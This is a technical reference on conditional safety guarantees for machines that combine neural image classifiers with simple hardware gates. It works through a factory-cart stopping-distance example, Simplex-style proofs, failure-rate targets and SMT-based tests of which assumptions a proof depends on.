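# Formal assumptions in safety guarantees for systems that combine neural classifiers with hardware logic

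## The parts of the system and what a conditional guarantee claims

Some machines that work near people use a neural network to interpret camera images, while much simpler logic, fixed in a chip or a safety controller, permits or blocks every movement. Researchers have built such systems for rovers, mobile robots and simulated cars. The design is attractive because engineers can prove properties of the simpler logic, for instance that the machine will always stop before an obstacle, however badly the network misreads the scene.

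Such a proof is about a mathematical model of the machine. It applies to the real machine only if the chip computes what its designers specified, messages arrive intact and on time, and the brake responds as the model assumes. If one of these assumptions fails, the machine may hit someone even though the theorem is still true. Work on these assumptions draws on control theory, formal verification (mathematically proving that a design meets its specification) and functional safety (the engineering discipline for equipment that must work correctly to keep people from harm).

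### From sensor to brake

The system has two sensors: a camera, which supplies images, and a range sensor, which supplies the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead. The range sensor may be a lidar, which measures distance with reflected laser light. The neural classifier is a trained network that assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes, here "person" or "no person". Its output goes either directly to the hardware gate or to a planner, which sends a proposed speed and route to the gate. The gate is simple fixed logic that permits or blocks a command, whatever the network proposes. Permitted commands travel over a bus, the shared wiring that carries messages between the machine's controllers, to an actuator, which turns them into force. In the example below, the relevant actuator is the brake.

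Every link can fail without anyone attacking it. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other embodied AI, lists calibration drift, intermittent power, heat, wear and random hardware faults among the causes of degraded sensing or control. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a command with the right values may still be unsafe if it takes effect too late, so the analysis has to cover the whole path from sensing to braking and cannot rely on average delays.

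### Why engineers add a gate

Object detectors miss people often enough to matter. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) ran YOLOv8, a widely used detector, on 2,693 photographs from the public COCO collection. It found 64.3% of the people in them. With a second network trained to reject images on which the detector was likely to fail, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the remaining images. Everyday photographs contain many small and half-hidden figures, so a detector on a cart in a well-lit aisle would probably miss fewer people. *Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments* (2025) reports a test closer to factory conditions, using synthetic images. The detector's recall, the share of objects present that it finds, was above 0.85 in all ten object classes, so it could still miss up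 to roughly one object in seven.

The detector also gives no warning when it misses something. It returns an empty result with the same confidence as when the aisle is empty, which Zimmermann and colleagues call a silent failure.

Methods exist for proving a neural network correct, but *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) judges that they require too much computation for the large networks in modern autonomous vehicles. A faster method would still need a precise statement to prove, and nobody has written down which arrangements of pixels show a person. The textbook chapter *Safety* concludes that engineers should treat learned models as unreliable components and build the system so that their mistakes do not cause accidents.

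Statistical testing provides a weaker kind of assurance. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, explains that testing gives a confidence interval for a network's error rate, not a hard upper bound. That interval is useful only if the test images resemble those the machine receives in service.

The gate avoids the problem. It descends from the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), which applies the architecture to a small rover with a camera and a lidar, describes its parts: a capable but untrusted controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches from the first to the second when the state of the machine becomes risky. The gate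 in this reference is a simpler version, in which the monitor compares a distance with a threshold and the safe controller is the brake. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) states that such a layer aims to limit the learned controller's authority, not to make that controller fully verifiable. The network must therefore have no way around the gate. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) calls for the same property in robots, through an "action gate" that enforces physical limits on low-level commands and that no plan can bypass.

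A gate that measures only distance is overly cautious, because it stops for a cardboard box as readily as for a worker. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) describes the same drawback in Simplex designs for mobile robots, where the unverified controller's freedom depends on the size of the safe operating region that engineers have certified for the backup controller.

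### Conditional guarantees and assurance cases

A conditional guarantee is a proved statement that a harm cannot occur as long as a listed set of assumptions holds. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give the idea a compact form. Let m be the model of the machine and x the material gathered at design time, such as calibration logs or brake tests. Let w be the real machine and e the environment in which it runs. Write Ĝ for the property proved about the model, G for the corresponding property of the real machine, and A for the assumptions, which concern all four items together, u = (w, e, m, x). With "⊨" read as "satisfies", the relation is:

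(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The first term is mathematical. If the equations of motion imply that the cart halts within 1.4 m, then it does so in the model, even if there is oil on the real factory floor. The second term is empirical and concerns whether this cart, on this floor, with these brake pads, behaves as the equations describe. Li and colleagues require that an assumption be falsifiable, so "the brake slows the cart by at least 2 m/s²" qualifies, but "the environment behaves reasonably" does not.

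The assumptions imply safety, but a violated assumption does not imply a collision. If the brake is weaker than assumed, the guarantee no longer covers the cart, but the cart may well still stop in time because the obstacle is further away or the load is lighter than in the worst case. Much of the later analysis depends on the size of the gap between losing the guarantee and causing a collision.

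Engineers do not always state these conditions carefully. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 research papers published between 2014 and 2024. When they sorted the assumptions by subject, 53.8% of the labels they assigned concerned modelling, and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. Explicit conditions on neural networks were rare even where systems relied heavily on them. The survey left out research on real-time scheduling and on security, so it offers little evidence of how carefully those fields state their timing conditions. It did cover sensing and perception, so the shortage of assumptions there is hard to explain by what the survey left out.

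A proof therefore needs an accompanying assurance case, which is a structured argument that links a safety claim to the evidence and assumptions behind it. The *Safety* chapter describes breaking the main claim into smaller claims until each is small enough to gather evidence for. The proof supports one of those smaller claims, while test records, failure data and inspections have to support the claims that the assumptions hold.

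### The cart and its stop distance

The running example in this reference is a factory cart that carries parts along a level aisle and must stop before reaching any obstacle in its path. The example's numbers are invented but realistic in size.

The cart's safe state, which it enters when something fails, is standing still with the brake applied. The autonomous forklift in *ADAPT* (2025) has the same safe state. It stops when it detects an obstacle and stays still until an operator tells it to resume. Stopping is not safe for every machine, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that an abrupt stop can itself cause harm if a robot is balancing or bearing a load. The cart is low and its load is secured, so this report assumes that stopping is safe.

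Four worst-case quantities describe how it stops:

- Its speed v is at most 2 m/s.
- The time t from the last range reading that permitted motion to full braking is at most 0.20 s. Sampling and the gate's computation account for 0.05 s, the bus for 0.05 s, and the onset of the brake for 0.10 s.
- Once the brake grips fully, the deceleration a is at least 2 m/s².
- The range sensor over-reads by an error e of at most 0.10 m, so an obstacle may be that much closer than the reading.

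The clock starts at the last reading that permitted motion because an obstacle may come within the critical distance just after that reading. The cart then keeps moving, with the obstacle undetected, until the sensor samples again.

During the delay the cart covers at most vt = 2 × 0.20 = 0.4 m. This counts the onset of the brake as time without any braking, which is pessimistic. The cart then slows from v to rest in v/a = 1 s at an average speed of v/2 = 1 m/s, and so covers v²/(2a) = 1.0 m. Adding the sensor error gives the stop distance:

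D = vt + v²/(2a) + e = 0.4 + 1.0 + 0.1 = 1.5 m

The gate permits motion only while the range reading exceeds 1.5 m. Suppose the reading is just above that and the sensor over-reads by the full 0.10 m. The obstacle is then just over 1.4 m away, and the cart needs at most 1.4 m to stop, so in the worst case it halts almost touching the obstacle. A real designer would add some clearance. The example leaves no margin when all four quantities are at their limits, so that the effect of each assumption stays visible.

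The guarantee for the cart is that it never hits an obstacle ahead of it, provided that the following hold.

- A1: The range error stays within its bound of 0.10 m.
- A2: The gate computes the stop rule.
- A3: The gate's command arrives within 0.05 s, or the brake controller detects its absence within that time and brakes.
- A4: The brake meets its delay of 0.10 s and its deceleration of 2 m/s².
- A5: The cart's speed is within its limit, and the obstacle does not approach.
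- A6: The classifier reports every person present. Only the second of the two designs below uses this assumption.

Some of these assumptions are more demanding than they look. A1 covers obstacles that the sensor misses, since a reading of "clear" with a pallet fork half a metre ahead is an over-reading far beyond 0.10 m. Bansal and colleagues address the same problem with lidar on a car. The detector they use is certain to find an obstacle at distance x only if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The minimum height therefore grows with distance, which limits the safe speed.

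A5 excludes many ordinary situations in a factory. The cart can take up to 1.2 s to stop after the last reading that permits motion, and a person walking towards it at 1 m/s covers 1.2 m in that time, which is most of the available distance. Bansal and colleagues similarly assume that all obstacles are static, and note that the guarantee still holds if an obstacle moves away. They also assume that sensors do not fail and that the brakes engage on command. The cart's assumptions are of the same kind, but those about the sensor and the brake are numerical so that engineers can test them.

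### Two designs for the same cart

In design one, the classifier feeds a planner that chooses speed and route, while the gate applies the stop rule using only the range sensor. If the classifier misses a worker in the aisle, the planner may send the cart toward the worker at 2 m/s, but the gate still blocks motion at 1.5 m. The guarantee depends on A1 to A5, not on the classifier's accuracy.

Design two keeps the stop rule and adds a speed rule: the gate allows 2 m/s only while the classifier reports "no person", and 0.5 m/s otherwise. The speed rule is meant for cases such as a worker stepping out from behind a rack one metre ahead. At 2 m/s the cart may need 1.4 m to halt, so a range sensor cannot stop it in time for an obstacle that first appears closer than that. At 0.5 m/s the cart needs 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5²/(2 × 2), or about 0.16 m, so it can stop in time if the camera saw the worker beside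 the rack and the cart had already slowed. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) reports similar reasoning for an orchard vehicle that slows or stops when it detects pedestrians, with neural networks among the detection methods tried. Its developers expected lower speed to shorten the stopping distance and give the safety controls more program cycles to detect a hazard.

The added protection depends on A6. A false "person" causes some delay at the factory, but a false "no person" lets the cart run past a worker at four times the intended speed, and no later part of the chain corrects the mistake.

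The two designs fall at different levels in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, which sorts uses of AI by their role. AI that makes automated decisions inside a safety function, as in design two, belongs to the first category on its scale. Design one fits level C, which covers AI that is outside the safety function but affects it indirectly, because a poor classifier makes the gate intervene more often. With strict enough separation, it might reach level D, for AI that has no effect on the safety function. The level matters because, for AI technology that neither existing standards nor supplementary methods can cover, the document identifies no adequate set of requirements except at level D. For systems whose correct answers are hard to specify, it suggests a design change that removes the risk from the model's influence and so moves the system to level C. Turning design two into design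 one would be such a change.

Bansal and colleagues go further and state that certification standards prohibit a safety layer from using unverifiable output of machine learning, but their paper argues for an exception. They let the safety layer use a neural lane detector, so that a car need not brake hard for an obstacle in the next lane. They prove that the car stays safe when its neural obstacle detector fails, provided that the lane detector is right. They compare this condition to the usual assumption that the brakes work. The comparison is logically fair, because the safety layer checks neither premise, but it is weaker as engineering. A technician can measure a brake's force against its specification on a test track, whereas the evidence for a classifier depends on how well the test images match future conditions in the aisle.

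### A target for the failure rate

No engineer can show that A1 to A4 will always hold, so the example needs a tolerable failure rate. The dangerous failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour that could lead to harm. Machine builders abbreviate it PFH. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a technical report on calculating PFH, expands the abbreviation as the probability of a dangerous failure per hour, though the quantity is an average frequency. The report cautions that different estimation methods can give different values because they make different simplifications.

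The cart's target is 1e-7 dangerous failures per hour, or one in ten million hours. Chip makers measure failure rates in FIT, where 1 FIT is one failure per billion hours, so the target is 100 FIT. At that rate, a fleet of a thousand carts, each running 4,000 hours a year, would have one dangerous failure about every two and a half years. Not every failure would injure someone, since a failed brake does harm only if something is in the cart's way.

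The figure is illustrative. A real project would derive its own from a hazard analysis, including how often people enter the aisle and how badly the cart could hurt them. This figure is convenient because it marks a boundary in IEC 62061, a standard for machine control systems that grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). In the table that Pilz's *IEC 62061* reproduces, SIL 3 covers rates from 1e-8 up to 1e-7 per hour and SIL 2 covers rates from 1e-7 up to 1e-6. The target applies to the whole safety function, so the sensor, gate, bus and brake have to share it. The standard's bands cover only random hardware failures, so a mistake in the gate's design or a worker whom the classifier fails to report needs separate evidence.

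## How a hardware gate supports a proof, and when the classifier must be right

The cart's guarantee holds whatever the network reports in design one, but part of the protection in design two depends on A6. The difference comes from the structure of the proof, which follows the pattern of the Simplex architecture. According to Nesti and colleagues, Simplex's original purpose in 1994 was to let engineers safely test new and complex controllers on critical equipment.

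### Recoverable states

A Simplex system repeats one cycle many times a second. The untrusted controller proposes a command, which only the decision module (another name for the monitor) can approve. The decision module works out where the command could take the machine and checks whether the fallback controller could still keep it safe from there. If so, the command goes through. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. The fallback need not do the same job as the controller it replaces. On the cart, for example, it is just the brake. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* treats this asymmetry as fundamental to Simplex.

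The decision module must do more than check that the next state is free of collisions. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that machines have inertia, so it may already be too late to correct course. For example, a cart moving at 2 m/s half a metre from a pallet will still be 0.4 m away after 0.05 s, but with its worst-case braking the collision is already unavoidable.

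The module therefore needs a stronger test. Let x be the state of the machine, which for the cart includes its speed and its distance from the obstacle. The next state after command u is f(x, u, w), where w is a disturbance, such as a patch of floor with less grip, that the model limits to a set W. A state is recoverable if the fallback, starting there and running indefinitely, keeps the machine safe under every sequence of disturbances from W. R is the set of recoverable states. Every state in R is safe, and if the fallback acts for one step from a state in R, the machine is still in R because the fallback can continue from there.

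The decision module passes u only if f(x, u, w) lies in R for every w in W. Safety follows by induction:

1. The machine starts in R.
2. Suppose it is in R at step k. If the module passes the command, the test ensures that the machine is in R at step k + 1. If the module refuses, the fallback acts, and the fallback never leaves R.
3. The machine is therefore in R at every step, and every state in R is safe.

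The network's only role in this argument is to produce u. Because the argument covers every possible u, nobody has to verify the network.

Engineers rarely know R exactly. They can test against a smaller set inside R and still be safe, but the gate will sometimes intervene unnecessarily. The cart's gate does this by ignoring the actual speed. A cart moving at 0.5 m/s could stop within about 0.16 m, but the gate still blocks it at a reading of 1.5 m.

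### The induction for the cart

Let g be the true gap between the cart and the obstacle. Let B be 1.4 m minus the distance the cart has covered since the last reading that permitted motion. Before the first such reading, the cart stands still and B is zero. The proof shows that g stays greater than B and that B never falls below zero.

- **Start.** The cart stands with its brake applied and touches nothing, so g > 0 and B = 0.
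- **A reading permits motion.** By A2, the gate permits motion only if the reading exceeds 1.5 m. By A1, the true gap then exceeds 1.4 m. B returns to 1.4 m, so g > B.
- **The cart moves between permissions.** Each centimetre of travel takes a centimetre from both g and B, so g remains the larger. This step needs the part of A5 about the obstacle, since the gap must not shrink for any other reason.
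- **B never falls below zero.** Without a further permission, the cart covers at most 0.4 m before full braking and 1.0 m after it. This needs A2 for the refusal itself, A3 for its delivery, A4 for the brake and the speed limit in A5.

Since g > B ≥ 0, the cart never touches the obstacle. A6 is not used.

The proof needs A5 to exclude obstacles that enter the aisle from the side as well as those that move towards the cart. If a person steps in from the side one metre ahead, the gap shortens without any movement of the cart, and the third step fails. The proof also does not cover a controller that restarts after a power dip while the cart is still rolling, because the starting condition is not met.

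The speed limit in A5 must also be enforced by something outside the planner, such as the gate itself or a trusted motor controller, because the planner chooses the speed and is untrusted. At 3 m/s the cart would need 0.6 + 2.25 = 2.85 m to stop, about twice the distance the gate allows for.

### The NASA proof and Black-Box Simplex

Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, proved the general pattern at NASA with PVS, a program that checks proofs mechanically. Their model combines continuous motion with discrete switching. It uses three conditions: S, that the machine is safe; M, that the monitor may leave the untrusted controller in charge; and G, that the fallback can still keep the machine safe. An engineer who wants the overall safety theorem for a particular machine has to prove three things:

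- At the start, S holds, and so does M or G.
- If the untrusted controller runs from a safe state until the next check, S still holds, and G holds if M has failed.
- From any state that satisfies G, the fallback preserves S however long it runs.

For the cart, S means no contact, M means a reading above 1.5 m, and G means a gap larger than the distance the cart still needs to stop.

The model allows for a monitor that checks only at intervals. The researchers applied it to a vehicle that must brake before a wall, and they found the limit on the time between checks while proving that example. The same limit applies to the cart. If its range sensor delivered a reading only every 0.10 s, as the lidar on Nesti and colleagues' rover does, the total delay would rise to at least 0.25 s and the stop distance to at least 1.6 m. A gate threshold of 1.5 m would then be too short, even if the gate's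 logic were flawless.

PVS removes the risk of errors in the reasoning, but the premises still need evidence. In the braking example, the premises are that the monitor's condition uses the vehicle's position and speed without measurement error, that the brake delivers exactly the modelled deceleration, and that the untrusted controller's acceleration stays below a known limit. On the cart, these premises correspond to A1, A4 and the speed limit in A5. Slagel and colleagues set aside the difficulties of deploying such a system in industry.

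Classic Simplex also requires someone to prove in advance that the fallback works, which is hard when the machine's motion is complicated. Mehmood and colleagues removed that requirement in Black-Box Simplex, where an unverified backup controller proposes a sequence of commands that begins with the untrusted controller's command. The decision module accepts the sequence only if it is permanently safe, meaning that the machine stays safe while it executes the sequence and then repeats the last command forever. If the module rejects a sequence, or runs out of time to check it, the machine continues with the last sequence that passed. The induction has the same form as before, except that the system carries a checked plan from step to step.

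In one simulated test, the backup plans for a group of F-16 aircraft came from neural networks designed for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft and no checking, two of them came within 175 feet of each other. With the decision module enforcing a separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. In another test, 12 simulated robots crossed a circle, and the module rejected the proposed plan 10 times. The robots never came closer than 1.724 units, and the required minimum was 1.7.

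The safety theorem still relies on a correct decision module, a sound model of the machine and a safe initial plan. It also requires disturbances to stay within the modelled range, and on physical robots a trusted low-level controller would have to carry out the commands. For seven robots with uncertain positions and speeds, the decision module has to compute the range of possible futures for 28 variables, which took about 1.5 ms on a laptop. The cart's backup plan is always to brake and stay put, so its gate needs only one comparison, and A2 is much easier to justify for that than for a program that predicts the motion of seven robots.

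The safety theorem would also hold for a decision module that rejected every command. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which they call transparency: the untrusted controller keeps full control if it proposes only recoverable commands and the other two parts are as good as they can be. Without this property, a factory cart could be safe but never deliver parts.

### A Simplex system for neural networks on one chip

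Nesti and colleagues tried to enforce the separation between proposing and permitting on a single chip. They used a hypervisor, a thin layer of software that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. One virtual machine runs Linux and the neural network. The other reads the safety-relevant sensors, runs the monitor and the fallback, and drives the motors. On the rover, the two sides exchange data through a pair of one-way memory buffers, so the network's side can send proposals but has no direct route to the motors. The hypervisor comes from Accelerat, a company some of the authors have ties to.

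Their first test system was a pendulum balanced upright on a rotating arm. The researchers approximated its recoverable states with an ellipsoid, and the monitor computed an index that equals 1 at the ellipsoid's edge. When the index reached 1, the safe controller took over, and the network regained control only after the index had dropped below 0.1.

However, the induction requires a test of the next state, and the monitor tests only the present one. A single bad command could in principle carry the pendulum from inside the ellipsoid to a state from which the safe controller cannot recover. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this, but they left out a prediction of the next state because computing time was short, the ellipsoid lies well inside the true recoverable set, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. These are sensible engineering reasons, but without the prediction the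 proof has a gap. The cart's stop distance closes the same gap by including the term vt, the distance the cart travels before the brake takes hold.

Over 10,000 samples, the slowest round trip from the safe side to the network took 3.976 ms, just under the 4 ms control period. This is only the slowest trip observed, so a longer run might include a slower one. A late answer does not necessarily endanger the pendulum, because the monitor checks whether the network's output is fresh and can switch to the safe controller if it is not.

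The rover's monitor uses only lidar, not the camera image. As an obstacle gets closer, the monitor limits speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stops the rover. The researchers set the distances for these steps by experiment because the wheels slipped on the corridor floor. The rover avoided collision when they drove it towards a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor issued the stop command within the lidar's 100 ms cycle.

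These runs support the design, but two details weaken the separation. First, the safe side of the rover runs a reduced version of Ubuntu Linux and ready-made robot software, which is far more code to trust than a comparator. Second, the distances at the sides are deliberately short, to avoid constant stops in a corridor about two metres wide. The paper justifies them partly by the network's maximum output of 1 m/s, but that limit is a property of the untrusted side, and the paper's simulated attack removed it by doubling the network's speed commands. The rover still reached the end of the corridor, with the monitor limiting its speed several times, but one successful run does not show that the side distances are sufficient at 2 m/s.

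### When a wrong class becomes a safety failure

One can test whether safety depends on a classifier by replacing its output with the worst possible value and repeating the induction. In design one, the proof still holds because no step uses the classifier's output. A poor classifier only makes the factory lose time, because the cart stops where it would have gone around with a better one.

The proof for design two must also show that the cart can stop for a person who steps out from behind a rack one metre ahead. If the classifier reports "no person" and the cart arrives at 2 m/s, then in the worst case it covers 0.4 m before the brake grips, brakes over the remaining 0.6 m and hits the person at about 1.3 m/s, even though the gate, bus and brake have all worked as specified. The stop rule still protects people whom the range sensor detects far enough ahead, so a classifier miss removes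 only the added protection. If the factory relied on that protection when it allowed people to work between the racks, A6 is as necessary as A1 to A5.

It is also a much harder assumption to satisfy. If someone steps out in this way once per operating hour, the classifier can miss at most one person in ten million if the cart is to meet its target of 1e-7 dangerous failures per hour. Confirming such a rate by testing would take tens of millions of encounters. The factory could avoid the problem without a classifier by setting a fixed limit of 1.6 m/s beside every rack, so that the cart would need 0.32 + 0.64 = 0.96 m to stop. However, this would lengthen every trip, even when nobody is near the racks.

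### Three guards from 2026

Several recent systems surround a neural network with deterministic rules. The rules make the output predictable for a given input, but the safety guarantee also depends on where the input comes from.

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that sits between a trained driving network and the car's controls. Five rules, including one for obstacles on the planned path and one for pedestrians, turn the current scene into limits on throttle, brake and steering. If the network's command breaks a limit, the guard substitutes the nearest command that satisfies them all. The guard has no learned parts, but it takes its object detections, map of the surroundings and planned path from the same run of the network that produced the command. If the network fails to detect a pedestrian,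 the pedestrian rule cannot account for that person.

Radar comes closest to an independent source, since it can register a solid object that the network does not recognise. But the guard counts only radar returns within a corridor around the network's planned path, and it narrows that corridor when the network appears to be steering around something. A wrong path can therefore cause the guard to ignore a real obstacle. The authors chose this filter because a fixed zone ahead of the car would cause needless braking for parked cars and for oncoming traffic on bends. Bansal and colleagues accepted a neural lane detector for much the same reason.

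By the test above, this is design two, and the authors state that their safety argument is conditional on correct perception. In simulation, the guard reduced collisions with pedestrians from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, and collisions with static parts of the scene from 15.0% to 7.7%, but the car drove too slowly on more routes and ran out of time more often. The guard is a worthwhile improvement over the unguarded network, but a pedestrian collision on 3% of routes that average 219 m is far from a guarantee of safety.

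The robot safety system in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) depends even more on its classifier. At design time, a language model helps to turn the text of a machine-safety standard into a distance rule similar to the cart's. During operation, a neural classifier detects people in camera images, software converts their positions into distances, and the robot slows or stops if someone is too close. The software can calculate a distance only for people the classifier has detected. Because this system uses the classifier where the cart's stop rule uses a range sensor, even its basic stop function needs an assumption like A6.

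Huang and colleagues measured the delay from image to decision over 10,000 cycles in three scenes. The longest was 57.66 ms, against averages of 35 to 40 ms. When they injected faults, the system detected a hung neural processor in 2.04 ms and a drop in supply voltage in 38.45 ms. It took 2.01 s to detect a sensor fault, because the designers had set a threshold of two seconds to avoid false alarms. The cart would travel 4 m in that time. A second, identical computer continues monitoring while the first recovers. This protects against the failure of one computer, but probably not against both detectors missing a person for the same reason. Huang and colleagues do not report a miss rate for the person detector, the figure on which the safety claim most depends.

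In *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems*, Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi (2026) propose putting the rules that coordinate AI components into an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable logic. Software would interpret the scene and send the chip short tokens, each with a topic, a sender, a time stamp and a confidence value. The chip would release an action only if the right tokens had arrived in time and with the necessary authorisation. It could block a stale or unauthorised message, but it would accept a prompt, authorised and confident report that the aisle is empty even if someone were standing there.

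The proposal also includes a separate layer next to the actuators that limits their force and can stop them independently of the layers above. That layer could serve as the gate in design one if it had its own way to measure distance. The work is still a concept, with no prototype or measurements.

### Correcting a network with a lookup table

If a guarantee has to depend on a network, designers can find all the network's mistakes in advance and store the correct answers. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to simplified versions of ACAS X, which tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. The designers of ACAS X computed the best advice for each combination of distances, angles and speeds on a grid. The resulting table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, too much for current aircraft computers, so researchers have trained small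 networks to reproduce it.

A Safety Net combines such networks with a much smaller table. After training, the developers run the networks on every grid point and, wherever an answer differs from the original table, store the correct one in the small table. In flight, the system checks the small table first and uses a network only if it finds no entry. The developers train and test on the same data. This would normally be a serious mistake, but overfitting does no harm here because the networks only have to reproduce a known, finite list. A poor network makes the small table larger, but the combined system still gives the right answer at every grid point.

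| | Horizontal advice | Vertical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the small table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The vertical networks are wrong at roughly 800,000 of some 36 million grid points (about 2%), and storing those exceptions takes up over 99% of the memory. A more compact file format would reduce the total to an estimated 20 MiB.

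The guarantee covers only the grid points. Real distances and speeds fall between them, and the system rounds each to the nearest point before it looks up an answer. The original table-based systems interpolate between neighbouring points, so the two kinds of system can give different advice for the same situation. An earlier version of the method, by another group, proved agreement over continuous regions, but only for a reduced problem in which both aircraft fly at constant speeds.

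The test problem is also much smaller than the real one. The horizontal version fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid for the full system would have about 1.2 billion points, compared with 53,792 in theirs. Even complete agreement with the table would not show that the table's advice is safe. Mehmood and colleagues, whose F-16 work used networks derived from the same family of tables, noted that the original calculation had not been proved correct.

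A Safety Net might suit the cart's planner if the planner worked from a few numbers, such as position and speed, but in design one the planner's mistakes are already harmless. The classifier in design two takes camera images. There are more than 10^2,000,000 possible colour images of 640 by 480 pixels, too many to check one by one, and no table lists the correct answer for each.

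## How to find the assumptions that carry the conclusion

The cart's guarantee has five conditions, A1 to A5, and design two adds a sixth. An engineer deciding which to test hardest needs to ask of each both whether the proof fails without it and whether harm follows when it is false, because the answers can differ.

Suppose worn pads reduce the cart's braking from 2 to 1.9 m/s². The proof no longer applies, because in the worst case the cart needs 1.45 m to stop and the obstacle may be 1.4 m away. But if the range sensor over-reads by only 0.02 m, the gap is at least 1.48 m and the cart still stops in time. The braking assumption is load-bearing, meaning that the safety conclusion does not follow without it. Even so, a small shortfall in braking will usually do no harm. An assumption is harm-relevant if its failure usually leads to harm, such as the assumption that the brake responds at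 all.

Harm can also occur while the proof remains valid. For example, a crate could slide off during hard braking and hit someone. The proof shows only that the cart never touches an obstacle, so it does not use the assumption that the load is secured.

### The deletion test

Automatic provers work by searching for a counterexample, a situation in which every premise holds and the claim is false. If none exists, the premises imply the claim. For a single stop of the cart, an SMT solver can run this search. Such a program decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once. Let r be the reading that last permitted motion, and g the true gap at that moment. With all quantities positive, the conditions are:

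r > 1.5, g ≥ r − e, e ≤ 0.1, v ≤ 2, t ≤ 0.2, a ≥ 2, vt + v²/(2a) ≥ g

A2 bounds r, A1 bounds e, and A5 bounds v. A3 and A4 together limit the delay t, and A4 limits the braking a. The last condition, that the cart needs at least the whole gap to stop, is the negated safety claim. No values satisfy all seven conditions, because the gap is more than 1.4 m and the cart needs at most 1.4 m to stop.

To run the deletion test, the engineer removes one premise, uses the solver to search for a counterexample, and restores the premise before removing the next. If the solver finds a counterexample, the conclusion depends on the removed premise, and the counterexample's values describe a specific accident.

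| Premise removed | One counterexample | Cart's speed at contact |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | The sensor keeps reporting a clear aisle with a pallet ahead | 2.0 m/s |
| A2 | The gate permits motion at every reading | 2.0 m/s |
| A3 | The stop command takes 0.55 s, and the brake controller does not react to its absence | 2.0 m/s |
| A4 | The brake manages only 1 m/s² | 1.4 m/s |
| A5, speed | The cart travels at 3 m/s | 2.4 m/s |
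| A5, obstacle | A person walks towards the cart at 1 m/s | 1.4 m/s |
| A6, design one | None exists | – |

The conclusion depends on all of A1 to A5. It depends on A6 only in design two, where removing A6 allows the accident beside the rack again.

The seven conditions above cannot yield the counterexample of a person walking toward the cart. They assume that g changes only when the cart moves, so the premise that the obstacle stands still is not a separate condition that the engineer can delete. To test that premise, the engineer has to introduce the obstacle's approach speed w, add w ≤ 0 as a premise, and change the last condition to vt + v²/(2a) + w(t + v/a) ≥ g. When w ≤ 0 is then deleted, the solver can return w = 1.

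### Minimal sufficient sets

A3 holds if the command arrives promptly or if the brake controller detects that it hasn't. Suppose an engineer lists these as separate premises and tests them by deleting one at a time. The proof still works each time because the other premise remains. The test therefore marks neither as a premise the conclusion depends on, although deleting both breaks the proof.

The remedy is to look for a minimal sufficient set, a group of premises that proves the claim but would not if any one were removed. The cart now has two such sets, one for each way of handling a late command. To find one, the engineer changes the procedure so that she leaves a premise out whenever the proof survives its deletion. The order of deletion determines which set she finds. A single pass is enough, because a premise the proof needs is still needed after others are removed.

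The method comes from work on unsatisfiable cores. *Hypergraph Neural Networks Accelerate MUS Enumeration* (2026) defines a minimal unsatisfiable subset as a set of constraints that cannot all hold together, but where removing any one lets the rest hold. In the cart's query, such a subset consists of the negated claim and a minimal sufficient set of premises.

One query covers one stop, but the cart's full proof is an induction, and for such proofs the tool often has to discover helper facts. Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen (2016), in *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties*, extended unsatisfiable cores to these proofs. An inductive validity core is a subset of the model's constraints that still suffices to prove the property. Plain deletion is slow here because each removal may force the tool to find a new proof with new helper facts. It reached a one-hour time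 limit on 19 of 476 models. A faster method reuses the unsatisfiable cores that the solver produces while checking a finished proof. With the solver Z3, this added an average of 17% to the proof time, but the cores were on average 21% larger than minimal ones. An engineer who uses the faster method may therefore test assumptions that the proof does not need.

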